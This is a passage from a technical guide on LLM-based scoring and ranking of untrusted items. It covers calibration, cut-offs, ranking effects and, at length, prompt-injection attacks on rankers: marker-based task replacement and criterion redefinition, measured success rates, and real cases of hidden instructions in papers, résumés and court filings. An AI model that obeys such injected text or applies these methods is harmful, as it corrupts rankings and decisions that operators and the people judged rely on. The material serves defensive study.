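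*From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a version of this problem that arose at LinkedIn without an attacker. A model there labels member profiles with qualifications, such as a nursing licence. The old system put many qualifications into one prompt and generated a list of yes/no answers, so each answer depended on the other qualifications and on the answers before it. The new system computes a separate yes/no score for each qualification. Reordering the qualifications changes at most 0.01% of the new system's decisions, while it changed at least 86 times as many in the old system. The new system also matched the old one's agreement with the reference labels using 45,000 training pairs instead of about 210,000.

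Separate requests were far too slow, at about 90 labels a second against 2,500 for the old system, because each request repeated the long profile. The engineers solved this by packing the profile and hundreds of qualifications into one sequence, with a mask inside the model that lets each qualification's tokens draw only on the profile and on themselves. Throughput rose to 1.9 times that of the old system. In the digest, the shared instructions are short and the items long, so the same method would only cut the input for 100 items from 100,000 tokens to 40,600. It also requires control of the software that runs the model, which an operator who rents the model doesn't have.

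Pointwise scores are easy to cache because each one depends only on the instructions and the item. If 500 subscribers share an interest, the software can score a post once and store the result, much as X's Grox does with its labels. A comparison applies only to the set of items compared. An operator investigating a suspicious pointwise score can also rerun that item alone.

*Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) offers a compromise: the model compares each item with the same reference passage. This takes 100 calls for 100 items, and if the operator supplies the passage, no two untrusted texts appear in the same prompt.

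### Accuracy on clean text

On text that nobody has tampered with, fine-tuned encoders often match or beat much larger prompted models. Valdes Gonzalez compared three encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets, using F1 averaged over all labels. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
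|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.84% | 96.48% |
| Short review phrases, positive or negative | 94.42% | 94.41% |
| News stories, four topics | 94.63% | 91.35% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 99.40% | 98.83% |

The encoders' lead is clearest on news topics, probably because the labels follow conventions that a prompt doesn't convey, such as whether a story about a technology company's shares counts as business or science. The encoders had the advantage of tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled training examples, which few operators have, while the prompted models may have benefited from being trained on these well-known datasets. Newer small models could score differently.

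Encoders' cost advantage over prompted models has shrunk. Valdes Gonzalez estimated $5 to $33 per million requests for the encoders and $192 to $2,702 for the prompted models, at January 2026 prices. A news request needed about 106 input tokens and one output token, so a million of them would cost about $11 at GPT-6 Luna's September price, close to the encoders' $6 to $10 for the same task. Encoders are still faster on short texts, but on long film reviews GPT-4o's typical response time was 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.62 for RoBERTa, the most accurate encoder.

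Small prompted models can be unreliable, as tests on spam show. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested mostly older models on 10,000 text messages, half of them spam. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B was right 55% of the time, close to chance. Mistral 7B reached 80% but flagged more than a third of the legitimate messages, while GPT-4 reached 92.75% but missed 14% of the spam. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4 to 97.18%, and fine-tuning brought Mixtral, a larger open model, to 98.61%, with both kinds of error below 2%.

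Hummel and colleagues' DistilBERT, a far smaller network than Mixtral, classified 98.75% of its 558 test messages correctly after one pass through the training data. That accuracy doesn't show that it is better than Mixtral, because only 71 of the messages were spam and always answering "not spam" would have scored 87%. DistilBERT missed five of the 71 spam messages.

An operator can also combine the two approaches. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa sorted survey responses by topic and passed those it classified with confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. Together they reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending every response to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is dated, but the arrangement works with any classifier and language model.

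### Which choice suits which task

These recommendations assume that strangers write at least some of the items.

| Task | Model | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching many readers to a shared pool of items | Embedding model, then a cross-encoder on the best few hundred | Similarity, then a yes/no score for each item |
| Spam or intent labels, with thousands of labelled examples | Fine-tuned encoder | Probability of each label |
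| A new task, or rules that change often | Small generative model with a prompt | Expected grade from 0 to 4, one item per question |
| Cases where the encoder is unsure | Larger generative model with a prompt | Yes/no score, one item per question |
| Final order of a shortlist from trusted sources | Larger generative model with a prompt | Setwise or listwise choice |

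## Setting the cut-off and sharing out the places

To choose a cut-off, an operator has to know what a given score means, and small models tend to score irrelevant items too high.

### What a score of 0.8 should mean

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) defines this to mean that a label with a score of 0.8 should be correct 80% of the time. To check this, an operator labels a sample by hand, sorts the items into ten bins by score, and compares each bin's average score with its share of relevant items. The average gap, weighted by the number of items per bin, is the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged.

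In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text, and promised that the probabilities were calibrated. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities with human judgments of 2,786 query-passage pairs from the 2021 round of TREC, a long-running American evaluation of search systems. Only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, against 42% for MiniLM, a small cross-encoder.

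Very small models can be far worse calibrated. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, asked an untuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 100 passages answered a query. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.5 kept all 100 passages. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the same cut-off kept 23 on average.

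The wording of the question also affects calibration. Jev's ECE was 0.075 when the question was whether a passage answers the query, and 0.224 when it was whether the passage is relevant, with a looser definition. Ranking quality hardly changed, so an operator who edits one sentence of the prompt may see the same order of items but need a different cut-off.

Some models give so many probabilities close to 0 or 1 that moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would change few verdicts. In one of the political-science tasks in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's.

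### How much small models overrate

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for TREC. The researchers asked the models for a yes/no verdict and, separately, for a grade on the same scale. The table gives the share of all verdicts that were higher or lower than the human one for the 2020 queries.

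| Model | Yes/no, too high | Yes/no, too low | Grade, too high | Grade, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.6% | 6.2% | 51.1% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.8% | 1.7% | 66.5% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3% | 4.4% | 55.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.4% | 2.8% | 44.6% | 6.6% |

Most of the inflated grades were only slightly too high. The models seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top grade but often gave it a middling one, so a cut-off in the middle of the scale lets many irrelevant passages through. The probabilities the models assigned to their grades didn't help to find the errors. Qwen3 gave its chosen grade an average probability of 0.974 when it wrongly accepted a passage and 0.977 when it rightly accepted one. The models also gave lower grades to summaries than to the longer originals, so they could grade short forum posts too low.

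These passages were harder to judge than most of the digest's items because search systems had already selected them as possible answers. For a reader interested in heat pumps, a post about football is easier to reject than one about swimming-pool pumps.

### Correcting the scores

Platt scaling corrects a score with two numbers fitted to hand-labelled items. It first converts the score p into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then computes:

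Corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

The number a spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, and b moves them all up or down. With the invented values a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.52. If a is positive, the correction keeps the items in the same order.

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues fitted the two numbers on 2,257 pairs from 2019, and Jev's ECE on the 2021 pairs fell from 0.211 to 0.100. On four collections about other subjects, the same numbers raised its average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted theirs on queries with about one relevant passage each and tested them on queries with many. The corrected scores were so low that hardly any passage reached 0.5, and one reranker's F1 at that cut-off fell from 51% to under 6%.

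The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of relevant items in the stream. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a probability should change with it. In terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p), the rule is:

New odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose the operator calibrates the model on a test set in which half the items are relevant. If 90% of the items scoring 0.9 in that set are relevant, the odds at that score are 9 to 1. In the nightly stream, 40 items are relevant and 1,960 are not, so the odds for the same score fall to 9 × 40 / 1,960 = 0.18, a probability of about 16%. The operator should therefore either use a test set with roughly the same proportion of relevant items as the live stream or apply this correction.

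Elkan's proof assumes that relevant items look the same in both places, and that irrelevant ones do too. Hostile authors break this assumption by changing what irrelevant items look like.

### A cut-off from the costs of the two mistakes

An item with probability p of being relevant can go wrong in two ways. Showing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong showing, and dropping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a wrong drop. Showing is the cheaper choice when p is above this value:

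Cut-off = cost of a wrong showing / (cost of a wrong showing + cost of a wrong drop)

If missing a relevant post is four times as bad for the reader as skimming an irrelevant one, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. When a router can send customers straight to automatic refunds, a wrong refund may cost nine times as much as an unnecessary referral to staff, which puts the cut-off at 0.9. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

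The formula works only with calibrated probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.9, at most one refund in ten should be wrong, but with scores like Jev's uncorrected ones, about one in three would be. Each question may also need its own cut-off. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were slightly too low for single yes/no questions but too high when it was asked separately about each of 28 emotions, because the separate questions didn't indicate that only one or two emotions usually apply. An intent classifier that scores each intent separately could have the same problem.

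In the digest, the twentieth-highest score is the real cut-off on a night when 81 items pass. The operator's own cut-off matters only on quiet nights, when it keeps the software from filling the digest with poor items. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues tested a rule that sets the length of each list from the calibrated probabilities by maximising the expected F1:

Expected F1 of the top k items = 2 × (sum of their probabilities) / (k + sum of all probabilities)

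Suppose four items have relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1. The estimated F1 is 2 × 1.7 / 4.1 = 0.83 for the top two and 2 × 2.0 / 5.1 = 0.78 for the top three, so the list should stop at two. On the 2021 queries, lists cut off this way using Jev's corrected scores averaged an F1 of 0.638, against 0.506 for always showing ten items. Choosing each length with hindsight would have given 0.778.

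### What passes the cut-off

Suppose the digest's cut-off passes 90% of relevant items, 2% of honest irrelevant items and 30% of hostile items. These rates are invented, and measured success rates for attacks vary widely with the model and the type of attack.

| | Items | Pass rate | Items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Irrelevant, honest | 1,940 | 2% | 38.8 |
| Hostile | 20 | 30% | 6 |
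| **Total** | **2,000** | | **80.8** |

About 81 items pass, and 45% of them are relevant. So far the hostile items have lowered that share only slightly, from 48%. The irrelevant honest items lower it most because there are so many of them. If the model overrated more of these and let 10% through, 236 items would pass and only 15% would be relevant.

### What ranking does to the 20 places

Ranking removes most of the mistakes made on non-hostile items. If the scores of relevant and irrelevant items each follow a bell curve of the same width, the two pass rates imply that the centres of the curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. On a night without hostile items, the 20 highest-scoring items would then include on average 19.3 relevant and 0.7 irrelevant ones.

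If the six successful hostile items score higher than everything else, ranking gives them the first six places. A source that wrote 1% of the input now has 30% of the digest. The six items also push out relevant posts almost exclusively, because relevant posts held nearly all the places. The result depends heavily on the assumption about their scores:

| Scores of the six hostile items that pass | Hostile places | Relevant places | Irrelevant, honest places |
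|---|---|---|---|
| Above every honest item | 6.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| Like the relevant items that pass | 2.8 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| Like the irrelevant honest items that pass | 0.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

An injected instruction to give the maximum score would produce the top row if the model obeyed it. An advertisement rewritten as a convincing diary would be closer to the middle row.

Raising the cut-off doesn't help in the top row, because it removes honest items first and the hostile ones keep their six places. At the same success rate, 67 hostile items, about 3% of the stream, would fill the whole digest.

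Six is also only an average. If one sender uses the same wording in all 20 items, they will probably succeed or fail together. The digest would then be normal on about 70% of nights and consist entirely of hostile items on the other 30%.

### Why the highest scores contain the largest errors

The same thing happens in milder form without any hostile author. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two adverts that each have a true click rate of 0.5. A model predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each with equal chance, so it is right on average. But if a system picks the advert with the higher prediction, that prediction is 0.6 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen advert is 0.55.

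Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim's (2019) lecture notes, which reproduce their figures, also contain a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. If the estimates are unbiased, B's overestimate averages zero, so A's averages zero or more.

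The overestimate grows with the number of options and shrinks when they really differ. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations of the error too high, and with ten it is 1.54 too high. By the same calculation, the largest of 1,940 independent errors is about 3.4 standard deviations above average, so an irrelevant post occasionally scores higher than a relevant one. If three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced a much lower figure in the original paper.

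Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. Fan and colleagues do something similar for adverts, where advertisers can be overcharged if a prediction is too high. Their method pulls every prediction towards the average by the same factor, so it leaves the ranking unchanged and would not take a place away from anyone. An operator could pull less certain scores down further, such as those of unknown authors, but that would change the order and make things harder for honest newcomers.

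Hostile authors set out to create exactly the kind of large error that ranking selects.

### When authors respond to the cut-off

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change themselves to get a better verdict. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a jury publishes a classifier and each contestant then decides whether changing their features is worthwhile, so the jury should choose its classifier with this response in mind. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple case in which contestants with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass, but anyone can raise their score a little by gaming the test. If the jury raises the pass mark to 52, its verdicts are all correct again, but contestants with a true score of 50 now have to game the test to pass.

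This remedy works only if gaming adds a limited amount to a score. A successful injection may raise an item's score from 5 to 100, and no cut-off can compensate for that. Hiding the rule doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to influence a classifier they can't see. Spammers presumably do this on X, which withholds its prompts.

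In this literature, gaming by someone who deserves to pass usually does no harm, because the verdict is still right. When places are limited, however, an author who inflates a relevant post can displace a better one. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic Ranking*, model such a contest and find that if everyone responds, the order stays the same and applicants gain nothing from the effort. The digest is worse off than this model suggests because most honest authors don't know they are competing.

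Liu and colleagues also find that making rewards partly random reduces the pressure to compete but leaves the selecting institution somewhat worse off. The digest could raise its cut-off and draw the 20 places by lot. With the bell curves used above, a cut-off that admits 28 relevant items, 5 irrelevant ones and the 6 top-scoring hostile ones would give the hostile items about 3 places instead of 6. The reader would get 14.4 relevant posts, slightly more than the 13.8 from ranking. On nights without an attack, however, the reader would get 17.0 relevant posts from the lottery and 19.3 from ranking.

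### What repeated tries add

An attacker rarely has to succeed with the first version of a text. If each version has a probability p of working, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the versions are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

Chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each version of a hostile text has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tests 40 versions has an 87% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95^40). Fourteen versions are enough for a better-than-even chance. Cutting the success rate to 1% lowers the chance with 40 versions to 33%, but the attacker can get back to 87% by testing about 200 versions, which costs about two cents with GPT-6 Luna.

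Real versions are not independent, because one author writes them for one model and they often share the same idea. Suppose the 5% success rate is an average over two equally common kinds of target, where 10% of versions succeed against the first kind and none succeed against the second. At least one of forty versions then succeeds against 98.5% of the first kind and none of the second, which gives 49% overall instead of the 87% expected if versions were independent.

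Published tests on AI agents, though not on scoring models, show a gap of this sort. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time and that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, where the formula predicts 38%. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, where the formula predicts almost 100%.

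The formula is not an upper limit, however, because an adaptive attacker's later attempts may be more likely to work than the earlier ones. An operator who measures only single attempts can't tell whether the formula's result is too high or too low, and has to test repeated attempts.

The optimizer's curse also affects the attacker. If the model's scores vary from run to run, the best of 40 versions probably got part of its score by luck and will tend to do worse on the live system. Attackers can reduce this effect by running each promising version several times. Scores taken from token probabilities vary much less between runs, so luck has little effect on them.

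## Text that tells the model what to answer

The digest example used an invented rate of 30% for hostile items passing the cut-off, but researchers have measured real rates for instruction injection, the most direct kind of hostile text. When a large model compares several items in one prompt, adding a few fixed sentences to one item often makes that item win more than 80% of the time.

### Two ways to hijack a comparison

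Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, describe two forms of this attack on models that rank search results. In both, the attacker adds a rare marker, such as a made-up word, to the hostile passage, along with instructions that mention the marker.

In task replacement, the hostile text tells the model to stop judging relevance and output the label of the passage that contains a specific marker. Finding a marker is much easier than judging relevance. The answer is a valid label such as "B", so software that only checks for valid labels will accept it. The attacker has to guess the expected answer format, because an instruction to reply with one letter doesn't suit a prompt that asks for a ranked list.

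In criterion redefinition, the model still looks for the most relevant passage, but the injected text defines relevance as containing the marker. The same wording works in any format, so the attacker needs to know only that a language model will rank the text. Qian and colleagues therefore consider it the more practical threat.

They attribute the success of both attacks to two weaknesses. A model may not distinguish a passage from the operator's instructions, or it may stop applying the original criterion when another instruction contradicts it. Their experiments measure how often the attacks work, so they can't show which weakness is responsible.

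### Success rates by model and format

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* and added more models, for a total range of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Both studies used queries and graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC. For each combination of model, format, attack and year, the researchers built 4,096 cases, each with two or four passages. The model first judged the clean case. The researchers then added the injected text to a passage that had not won and ran the case again. The attack succeeded if the model now chose that passage, or put it first when asked to order all four. The success rate is the share of successes among cases with a valid answer, which excludes replies the software couldn't read.

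The replication largely agreed with the original. For the eight models in both studies, success rates on pairs and on choosing one of four differed by less than six percentage points on average. The rates for ordering a list differed more, partly because the original task-replacement text for lists contained an error that caused invalid answers. Yin and colleagues corrected the error but left that setting out of most later comparisons.

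The table gives their success rates on the 2019 queries, with the injected text at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pair, task replaced | Pair, criterion redefined | Best of four, task replaced | Best of four, criterion redefined | List of four, criterion redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 75% | 76% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
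| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16% | 4% | 8% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 92% | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5 XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid answers |

Task replacement works best on pairs, while criterion redefinition works on every format if the model is large enough. In pairs, Qwen3 1.7B followed the order to find the marker almost every time but adopted the new definition of relevance in only 3% of cases. Finding a word is probably easier for a very small model than applying a new definition.

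Larger models were usually easier to hijack. When Gemma 3 had to choose the best of four passages, task replacement succeeded 8% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 56% against the 4-billion model and 94% against the 12-billion model. The usual explanation is that larger models follow instructions better, including injected ones.

Qwen3 0.6B doesn't fit this explanation. On pairs, it was the easiest Qwen3 model to hijack by task replacement, and criterion redefinition worked on it 75% of the time, compared with 3% for the next size up. Averaged over all formats, attacks and placements, the success rate was 50% for Qwen3 0.6B and 43% for Qwen3 1.7B. Yin and colleagues point out another counterexample, among larger models: the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted better than the 8-billion version in a web-search test by Qian and colleagues. An operator therefore can't infer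 a model's resistance from its size and has to test the exact model.

These rates depend more on the model than on the subject of the text. Yin and colleagues repeated the tests on collections covering medicine, scientific claims, arguments and encyclopedia entries. The models' rates on these collections had a correlation of 0.97 with their rates on the web-search passages.

### What the attacks do to a ranking

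A successful hijack does little harm if it swaps one irrelevant passage for another. To measure the damage, Yin and colleagues used nDCG@10, which gives an item more credit the higher it ranks:

DCG@10 = sum over positions i from 1 to 10 of (relevance grade of the item at i) / log2(i + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / DCG@10 of the best possible order

Suppose only three posts are relevant, each with grade 1. In the best order they come first, and DCG@10 is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. If one hostile item takes the top position, the relevant posts move down to positions two, three and four. DCG@10 falls to 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 1.56, and nDCG@10 is 1.56 / 2.13 = 0.73.

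In the experiment, a keyword search supplied 100 passages per query, and the model sorted them by repeatedly choosing the best of four. The researchers injected text into every irrelevant passage, testing both attacks at the start and at the end of the passage. The average nDCG@10 across 15 models and these four combinations fell from 0.658 to 0.295.

| Model | No attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
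| Keyword search alone | 0.506 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.718 | 0.256 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.673 | 0.406 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.724 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.729 | 0.144 |
| Flan-T5 Large (0.8B) | 0.660 | 0.670 |
| Flan-T5 XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The overall average understates the damage to most models because three of the 15, Gemma 3 1B and the two Flan-T5 models, hardly changed. The average for the other 12 fell from 0.691 to 0.235. Those 12 ranked worse than the keyword search in 47 of their 48 attacked runs, so an operator under this attack would have done better without the model. The models that ranked best on clean text also lost the most. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was better than Gemma 3 4B on clean text but far worse under attack.

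### Where the text sits and how long the item is

Qian and colleagues suggested that the position of the injected text in the passage makes no difference. Yin and colleagues found this to be roughly true for pairs, with one large exception. Criterion redefinition hijacked Qwen3 32B 95% of the time when placed at the end of the passage and 58% when placed at the start.

Placement mattered more when the model chose from four passages. Text at the end of a passage usually worked better, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. It also did more damage to the ranking for 14 of the 15 models, lowering nDCG@10 by a further 0.11 on average, probably because these models give more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt. Text at the start can still do severe damage. Criterion redefinition lowered Llama 3.3 70B's nDCG@10 to 0.098 when placed at the end of the passage and to 0.105 when placed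 at the start.

Shorter items were generally easier to exploit. Success rates were highest on the encyclopedia entries, which average 50 words, and higher on medical abstracts of about 160 words than on arguments of about 290. Yin and colleagues suggest that an instruction stands out less in a long text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the scientific abstracts average 214 words and were harder to exploit than the longer arguments. Those abstracts use a simpler grading scale, which changed how the researchers built the cases. Adding neutral text to the same passages would separate the effect of length from that of the grading scale.

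The homeowner's post about heat pumps is 300 words long, so rates measured on 56-word search passages may overestimate the rates for a digest of such posts. But attackers can keep their own items short.

### Resistance and incapacity

The Flan-T5 models resisted both attacks. The attacks' average success rate across pairwise comparisons and choices among four was 3.2% for the smaller model and 3.3% for the larger. Both are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes each prompt token using the tokens before and after it, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. Most current chat models have only a decoder, which processes each token using only earlier ones.

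With 3 billion parameters, Flan-T5 XL scored 0.695 on clean text, the same as Llama 3.1 8B, so poor ranking doesn't explain Flan-T5's resistance. Yin and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Reading in both directions may make the model less sensitive to an instruction at the end, and its original training, which involved restoring missing text, may help it notice passages that don't fit.

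There are two reasons for caution. Flan-T5 could not produce a valid ordered list even without an attack, which limits it to simpler formats. The study also used the same fixed texts on every model, but Flan-T5 is public, so an attacker could download it and look for wording that does work.

Gemma 3 1B looks just as safe in the table of success rates, with an average of 8% over all settings, but its ranking was already so poor that the attack could hardly make it worse. It scored only 0.233 on clean text, less than half the score of the keyword search, because it often failed to give a valid answer.

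Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same pattern with much larger models. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The review form required an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The injected text was two plain sentences placed before the paper. One version praised the paper and asked for high scores, and the other criticised it and asked for low ones. The table shows how many ratings were not on the form and how many papers got a rating that favoured acceptance.

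| Model | Ratings not on the form | Accepted, no injection | Accepted, praise injected | Accepted, criticism injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

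GPT-5 mini gives the clearest result because its acceptance rate had room both to rise and to fall. Most of the other models accepted nearly everything to begin with, so praise could raise their rates only slightly, but criticism brought several of them down to zero. By comparison, human reviewers favoured acceptance in 43% of their ratings.

The measure barely changed for the three models at the bottom, but more than half of their ratings were numbers the form doesn't allow, such as 4. Those ratings can't count as acceptances, so the measure would hardly change even if the injection had an effect. The ranking experiments suggest that Qwen3 32B is not robust, since the injection succeeded in at least 90% of cases in every format in the first table. A test of resistance is therefore informative only for a model that does the task properly on clean text.

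### From these experiments to a real feed

Yin and colleagues describe their ranking experiment as unrealistic because an attacker would need to know which passages are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. In the digest, that would mean 1,960 hostile items a night instead of 20.

Reaching the top is harder for a single hostile passage. In the experiment's sorting procedure, a passage at the bottom of the 100 has to win about four comparisons in a row to get there. Task replacement succeeded 87% of the time when Qwen3 8B chose from four. At that rate, if the comparisons are independent, the passage would reach the top on the first pass 57% of the time. If it doesn't, it can still reach the top ten later.

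Many systems also run a search that uses less compute to select items for the model, and injected text can make an item less likely to pass that search. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested altered product listings in a complete search system. The researchers added fixed instructions to listings that the model had ranked tenth out of ten. The listings rose to about fourth place on average when the researchers kept them among the candidates. When the listings had to pass the search again, keyword search returned only 51% of them and embedding search 68%, because the added text had weakened their match with the query.

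This protection is limited. A listing in tenth place is close to being dropped anyway, and the same study found that attacks did better from sixth place. Injected text that another language model had written and refined for the product survived the search 87% to 98.5% of the time.

The ranking studies also left out pointwise scoring. Qian and colleagues worded both attacks as comparisons, telling the model to prefer the passage with the marker over the others. Keuper's reviews are closer to pointwise scoring, because each model rated one paper by itself. The rise from 54% to 100% shows that text in an item can raise its score even when the model rates it alone. But these were serious research papers, and an advertisement for boiler maintenance would start from a much lower score.

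An attacker can exploit a pointwise scorer without changing the model's preferred answer, because software with a cut-off can react to a shift in probability alone. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested TypeSafe's decision model Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and found that injected instructions shifted the probabilities but seldom changed the top answer. *Nudge the Judge* (2026) describes an application that accepts Jev's judgment only if its confidence is at least 0.5. An injected instruction moved the confidence across that threshold, which reversed the application's decision although the model's answer stayed the same.

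### How often people try it

Most documented attempts use text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white page or letters one point high. Whether such text reaches the model depends on how the software reads the file. Keuper found that tools extracting the text stored in a PDF passed hidden sentences on as ordinary text, while tools working from an image of the page missed them. The digest's software strips out formatting, so a white sentence on a web page would reach the model like any other sentence.

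Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, writes that the threat became prominent in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on web pages to make the language model in Microsoft's Bing give false information. Job applicants then hid instructions in their résumés, and scientists later did the same in their papers. Lin searched for typical phrases on 7 July 2025 and found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave a detailed outline of strengths to emphasise and only trivial weaknesses to mention. Some authors defended the text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would not need to ask for praise.

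The 18 are a minimum and don't measure the rate. Authors can insert such text for the review and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and a search for known phrases misses new phrases.

Résumés allow a better estimate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). Their detector looks for text with suspicious size, colour or visibility, then uses a language model to judge whether that text is an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

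Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks found both false positives and missed cases. In a subset of 62,029 résumés, the detector flagged 793, and a manual review of samples suggests that about 683 of those were correct. It missed 41 that a second detector found. If the same error rates held everywhere, the true share would be about 0.94%. A check of 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, up to 3% of the unflagged résumés could still contain it.

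Only about 139 of the flagged résumés, roughly one résumé in 1,400, contained instructions for a model on what to answer. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden content, such as lists of skills or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Hidden keywords also appear in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models, so some applicants were probably aiming at older keyword filters. None of the flagged text was an optimised string.

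The trend is less clear than the total. In the dataset with the longer history, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, the estimated number of flagged résumés kept growing because the number of applications grew.

According to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*, a plaintiff without a lawyer tried the same trick in Connecticut on 24 July 2026, filing a motion with hidden instructions for any AI that might read it. Ifrah Law describes this as apparently the first confirmed attempt aimed at an American court. The instructions, in white three-point type, told the model to agree with the filing. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space on the page. This led to a court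 order, which the law firm Alston & Bird dates to 6 August. The judge let the case continue but made the plaintiff file on paper from then on. The plaintiff told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems.

Brazilian courts have punished lawyers for similar text. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that one court fined two lawyers for hidden instructions telling the court's AI tools not to challenge their petition. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records a case in which a Bahia labour court's AI tool detected the hidden text.

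### How often it works

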